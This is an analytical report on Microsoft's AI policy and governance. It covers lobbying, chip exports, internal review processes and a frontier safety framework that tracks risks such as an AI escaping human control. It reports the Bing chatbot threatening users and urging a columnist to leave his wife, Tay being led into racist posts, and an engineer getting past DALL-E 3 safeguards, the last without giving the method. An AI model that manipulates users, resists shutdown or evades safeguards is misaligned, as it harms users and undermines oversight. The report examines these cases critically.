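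Microsoft's record on the proposed ban on state AI laws is mixed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* found that companies had mostly left the lobbying to their associations, but it quotes Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warning against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that Microsoft had not raised the subject in its written advice on federal AI policy earlier in 2025, although several competitors had. The Guardian reported that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, told fellow scientists that having no regulation would hold the field back. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025.

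Wanting a single national law is consistent with everything Smith has said since 2023. But the 2025 ban would have blocked many state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Supporting that is hard to reconcile with the company's view that AI needs at least as much regulation as milk, and Microsoft did not publicly distance itself from INCOMPAS when it had the chance. This is the critics' best American evidence, although it shows more clearly that Microsoft tolerated its association's lobbying than that it directed it.

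The preemption effort has since changed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In June 2026 a bipartisan House group released a draft bill that would override some state laws (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The draft would also give large developers federal duties, including independent audits, a requirement that IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* traces to a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. Microsoft could support this kind of preemption without contradicting Smith.

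### Safety bills that resemble Microsoft's proposals

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, offered a closer test because it contained much of what Microsoft had proposed the year before. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to report safety incidents, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training such models, which is close to the "know your customer" duty in Microsoft's blueprint. OpenAI, Google and Meta openly opposed the bill. Microsoft was less prominent in the debate, but it did not campaign for the bill either.

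Microsoft could reasonably have preferred a federal law, or objected to parts of the bill such as its liability provisions. But if it wanted these duties enacted, it had a chance to say which ones it would accept. California and New York later passed lighter laws centered on published safety plans and incident reports, and Microsoft does not appear to have been a leading advocate of those either.

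Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, is the nearest federal equivalent to what Smith now wants. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) sets out the bill's terms. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Refusing could cost at least $100,000 a day. The agency could recommend fixes but not block the release, so the law firm calls the bill "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

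Constantin reported that Smith asked in October for compulsory incident reports and possible government sign-off. Those requests go further than Warner's bill, which would create a voluntary reporting system, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Microsoft does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Its second-quarter lobbying report does not show its position either, because Microsoft signed the report the day before Warner introduced the bill.

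Microsoft may have commercial reasons to hesitate. Giving model weights to the NSA would not reassure the foreign customers whom Smith fears losing. Warner's package also includes a separate bill that would require large datacenters to disclose their electricity and water use, have the government publish the figures, and override confidentiality agreements that prevent disclosure. In Europe, Microsoft asked the Commission to keep comparable information secret. King & Spalding considers the bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends, so endorsing the testing requirement now would carry little risk for Microsoft.

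### Chip exports and the United Arab Emirates

Microsoft has taken clear positions on chip exports under its own name. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, while China and other adversaries could not buy them at all. Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on how many they could buy.

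Smith criticized those limits in a post that February. He argued that customers in the middle group would conclude they could not rely on American suppliers and would turn to China. He still supported security standards for the datacenters that receive the chips. In May 2025, before the rule's main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia and other companies had also opposed it, so the decision can't be credited to Microsoft alone.

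The limits would have affected Microsoft's plans in the UAE, among other places. In April 2024 Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and Smith had joined its board. American officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Under the deal, G42 accepted security commitments backed by both governments and agreed to run its AI applications on Azure. Microsoft argued that the deal would pull an important Gulf company away from China, and it also gained a large cloud customer.

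Two Republican committee chairmen in the House did not accept the security argument. In July 2024 they asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the deal went further, because they feared that American technology could reach China through the UAE. Security commitments reduce that risk, but each additional shipment of chips increases what the United States would lose if those commitments failed. Microsoft earns more as its presence in the UAE expands, but the security benefit of drawing G42 away from Huawei does not grow in the same way.

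Microsoft's presence in the United Arab Emirates has grown quickly. The $15.2 billion investment it announced in November 2025 covers 2023 to 2029 and includes its stake in G42. Smith said the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there under licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. He presented the licenses as proof that Microsoft had met strict security conditions. His position is awkward because he runs the division that lobbies on export rules and joined the board of G42, whose growth depends on those rules.

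Microsoft took the opposite side on sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other restricted countries. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft supported the proposal. Nvidia, which would have borne most of the cost, opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

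Both positions could follow from the principle that American companies should be free to run secure datacenters in friendly countries and that China should not get the best chips. But each position would also have helped Microsoft obtain chips or given it more places to use them. The security and sales arguments are easiest to separate in the Diffusion Rule's provision for large cloud companies. It would have let approved American firms build in the middle group of countries without a license for each shipment, provided that they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of them. Such a cap would limit the damage if one host government proved unreliable, but it would also directly restrict Microsoft's expansion. Smith wanted to remove the numerical limits and keep the security standards.

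## Whether the Office of Responsible AI restrains Microsoft's own products

The Office of Responsible AI can impose conditions on a product before release, and Microsoft has turned down some projects after its reviews. But the company doesn't say how many reviews end in refusal, so outsiders have to judge the office mainly by a few well-known cases. Those cases suggest the office has more influence over narrow uses of AI, such as facial recognition for police, than over major products that Microsoft wants to release quickly.

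### How a Sensitive Uses review works

A team must report an AI system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Examples in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) include software that decides who gets healthcare first, workplace safety alerts, and cameras in public spaces. In the 2022 version of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft told teams to recheck their systems against these criteria at least once a year.

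Some uses face stricter limits. The office keeps a list of "restricted uses", according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft added to the list when the EU banned practices such as social scoring, as its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organizations, describes the review. An employee reports the case through a central tool, which sends it to a Responsible AI Champ, a colleague trained to apply the rules in that part of the company. The champ and the Office of Responsible AI gather the facts, assess the possible harm and look for guidance in similar cases. If they find none, or need more expertise, a working group of the Aether committee considers the case. The hardest cases go to Aether itself, which advises Microsoft's senior leaders,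 who make the final decision.

This seems to be an older arrangement. By 2025 the office had its own Sensitive Uses team, which included engineers, lawyers and social scientists. A panel of experts from elsewhere in Microsoft helped with difficult cases.

The Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and Scott, meets quarterly. Its members are corporate vice presidents who are responsible for their groups' compliance with the rules. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that its system could "convene leadership to make tough calls", and Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* calls the Council a forum for the biggest challenges in AI. Microsoft does not explain in either document when a case must go to the Council or what happens if Smith and Scott disagree. A dispute probably reaches them through the office or the vice president whose product is under review.

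A review can end with advice, extra safeguards, a narrower project or a refusal. In the training page's example, a police agency wanted facial recognition for traffic stops, prison check-in and moving prisoners around a prison. The reviewers rejected its use in traffic stops because errors could lead to wrongful arrests, especially of women and minorities. They allowed a trial of the two prison uses if staff were trained and people kept control of decisions. The agency also had to consult Microsoft again before going further.

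Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes a similar refusal to a California police department that wanted the technology in body and dashboard cameras. Smith spoke publicly about such a case in 2019, so the accounts probably describe the same request. If so, Microsoft's best-documented refusal is more than seven years old and concerned one customer's project rather than a major product.

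### The rebuilt Standard and the 2026 figures

Microsoft rebuilt the Responsible AI Standard because a modern AI product may combine several models with outside tools and data, and the risks depend on the combination. The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind at Microsoft, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers on its websites and in its products.

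The Developer Chapter's core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application. Its scenario requirements apply only in particular situations, such as when a system acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with some independence. A chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their feelings would have to meet the core requirements and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires measures to stop the chatbot from behaving like a person and to discourage emotional entanglement, with more protection for young users. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* that some of the strictest measures now also apply to AI with significant uses in cybersecurity. The new design lets Microsoft add rules for a new risk without rewriting the rest.

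From July 2025 to June 2026 the office handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. To manage that number, it has employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns the applicable requirements, so many of these reviews probably involve little expert time. Microsoft twice says that more than 30 percent of the Sensitive Uses cases concerned agents or similar systems, but on a summary page it applies that figure to the 2,500 releases. The first version is more likely to be right because it appears in the detailed account of the cases.

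In its account of the reviews, Microsoft does not disclose how many products it refused, delayed or changed, so the totals don't show whether the reviewers were strict or approved almost everything. Microsoft says Sensitive Uses reviews lead to requirements that "often go beyond" the ordinary rules, but does not say how often.

The published case studies show reviewers and product teams adding safeguards. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. For Copilot Voice, the team built a check that blocks speech too different from the voices on offer, so the product can't imitate a real person. Another team made an image model's filters stricter to protect children, although this blocked some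 harmless pictures. These are real limits, but Microsoft chose the examples, and it released the product in each one.

Independent auditors have certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and several other products under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms that Microsoft has a working management system, but not that its release decisions were good.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

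Models that could cause harm on a national scale fall under a separate policy, which Microsoft updated in February 2026. It tracks five capabilities:

- helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks
- doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research
- escaping effective human control
- manipulating people's behavior or beliefs at scale

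The early checks are general tests of abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft runs them during and after training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. If a model does well enough to need the deeper assessment, testers try to bring out its full abilities with extra training and tools. They then rate each dangerous capability low, medium, high or critical.

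For weapons, a model rates high if it gives meaningful help to an expert developing a new threat, or to someone with a general science education developing a known one. For autonomy, the high level includes completing a range of tasks that would take a person several days. Low and medium models can be released under the ordinary rules. A high or critical model needs safeguards that bring its rating down to medium or below. If Microsoft can't achieve that, it promises to pause development and deployment.

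Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation as risks in 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for either, so outsiders cannot tell what result would stop a release. This gap is awkward given the company's draft code of conduct. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code would bar Microsoft's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The existing thresholds also leave room for judgment, since Microsoft does not define "meaningful" help.

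The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision to deploy. Microsoft doesn't name them, but they probably include Smith and Scott. They must decide whether the safeguards work and whether the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risks. The policy mentions internal audit and board oversight but gives no outsider a veto.

The framework also does not cover all of Microsoft's products. It governs models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that Microsoft has substantially retrained. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells without much retraining appears to fall outside it, so Microsoft relies partly on the developer's own safety policy for many of its most capable products.

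### How outside researchers have scored Microsoft

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft got 18 percent, equal to the median. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

| Area | Microsoft | Median | Highest company score |
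|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 28% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% |

These scores measure written commitments against a deliberately demanding standard. They do not show whether Microsoft's practice is better or worse than its policy. They appear to cover the 2025 version of the framework. The 2026 version has more on how Microsoft looks for new risks and models how harm might happen, so it might score higher in the first row.

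Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested the 2023 promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. Microsoft was one of six companies that scored at least 60 percent. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the top score of 83 percent. Microsoft was not among the eleven companies that got zero for securing their model weights. Because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, a company could lose points for something it had done but not made public.

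Microsoft has kept some promises that are easy to check. It said in 2023 that it would publish an annual transparency report and has done so since 2024. It also promised a frontier framework at the Seoul AI summit and published it in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that made the same promise but did not publish one. California's frontier AI law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

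### Emotion recognition and Azure Face

Microsoft's clearest act of restraint came in June 2022, when it announced that it would retire tools in its Azure Face service that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces. It also withdrew tools that guessed attributes such as age and gender. Crampton said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and that inferences from facial expressions might not hold across regions and groups. Existing customers had a year to stop using the tools. Microsoft also made customers apply for permission to use facial recognition and explain what they wanted it for.

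The withdrawal is stronger evidence of restraint than a safeguard added before launch, because customers were already using what Microsoft removed. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people, reasoning that the tools could help there. The commercial cost was probably small for a company of Microsoft's size, so the decision shows that the office's rules can end a minor product, but it is weaker evidence of how they would affect a central one.

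### Bing and the cut to the Ethics and Society team

In March 2016, before the Office of Responsible AI existed, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of launch because users had led it to post racist messages. Microsoft apologized and said it had not foreseen that kind of coordinated attack.

The Office of Responsible AI already existed in February 2023, when Microsoft previewed a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot threatened some users. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. About ten days after launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, saying that very long chats could confuse the model and that some problems would only appear in public use.

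Microsoft later said that it had tested Bing extensively with OpenAI before the preview and had released the product in stages to fix problems early. The new limit came quickly, which supports that defense. But long conversations are an ordinary use of a chatbot, and thorough testing of them should have led to a limit before launch.

A more serious allegation concerns an earlier test. Since 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI had run a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before their first release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first said the test had used no OpenAI model, but later backed away from that denial. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) also describes an unapproved test in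 India.

Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4. That could be true even if the test came before the review. If the allegation is right, a product team was able to give the public access to a frontier model before the board reviewed it, which is a worse problem than a review that missed something.

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. It had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording obtained by Platformer, a Microsoft executive told the team that Scott and Nadella were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

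Microsoft responded that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, so the layoffs don't show that it abandoned internal review. But the layoffs removed people who worked with engineers early in a product's design, when changes are easier than just before release.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, found in December 2023 that he could get past the safeguards on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. Jones says he deleted the letter after Microsoft's legal department told him to, and that the department never explained why.

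In March 2024 Jones wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image tool. He said it produced violent and sexualized images of women even when the user had not asked for them, and he wanted Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. CNBC reproduced some of the images. Microsoft replied that it had strong internal channels for such concerns and had encouraged Jones to use them. It had said earlier that his method did not get past the safety filters in its own image products. After CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had identified.

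The legal department may have had an ordinary reason to act, such as stopping an employee from publishing a way around a safeguard. But the episode is relevant because the department belongs to the same division as the Office of Responsible AI. Jones asked the board committee that oversees responsible AI to investigate the department's decisions, and Microsoft does not appear to have published any findings. Microsoft says it has since updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI.

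### Services for an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the new reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off a unit of Israel's defense ministry from some cloud storage and AI services. He said the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

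Cutting off a government customer is a substantial step, and few technology companies have done anything similar. But journalists found the problem, and Microsoft's first inquiry had missed it. Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the unit's data because it respects customers' privacy, so it relied on its own business records and the newspapers' sources. A cloud company should not freely read its customers' files, but this means a review before a sale can't establish what the customer does afterward. Microsoft kept its other work with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

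### Review, lobbying and legal defense under one executive

Critics can reasonably see a conflict of interest in Smith's control of product review, legal defense and lobbying. If a reviewer writes that a product is dangerous, the document might help someone who sues Microsoft or a legislator who wants a stricter law. Smith's division therefore has a reason to keep such findings private or phrase them cautiously, even if everyone in it acts in good faith. The Office of Responsible AI has a similar conflict because it also works on public policy.

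The counterargument is that a review needs a powerful executive behind it. Smith can take a dispute to Scott or Nadella as an equal or near-equal. A small independent ethics team could write franker reports, but product managers could ignore them. Lawyers also have their own reasons to stop a risky release, because they would have to handle the lawsuits and investigations that followed. What happened in 2023 fits this view. Microsoft closed the Ethics and Society team, which sat among the engineers, and kept the Office of Responsible AI, which was under Smith.

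Both arguments can be right. Smith's rank helps the office get a product changed, while his other duties give him reasons not to tell the public what was wrong with it. His rank has limits, since Scott, who leads the Council with him, reportedly pressed staff to release products quickly. When the two agree to go ahead, only Nadella and the board can overrule them.
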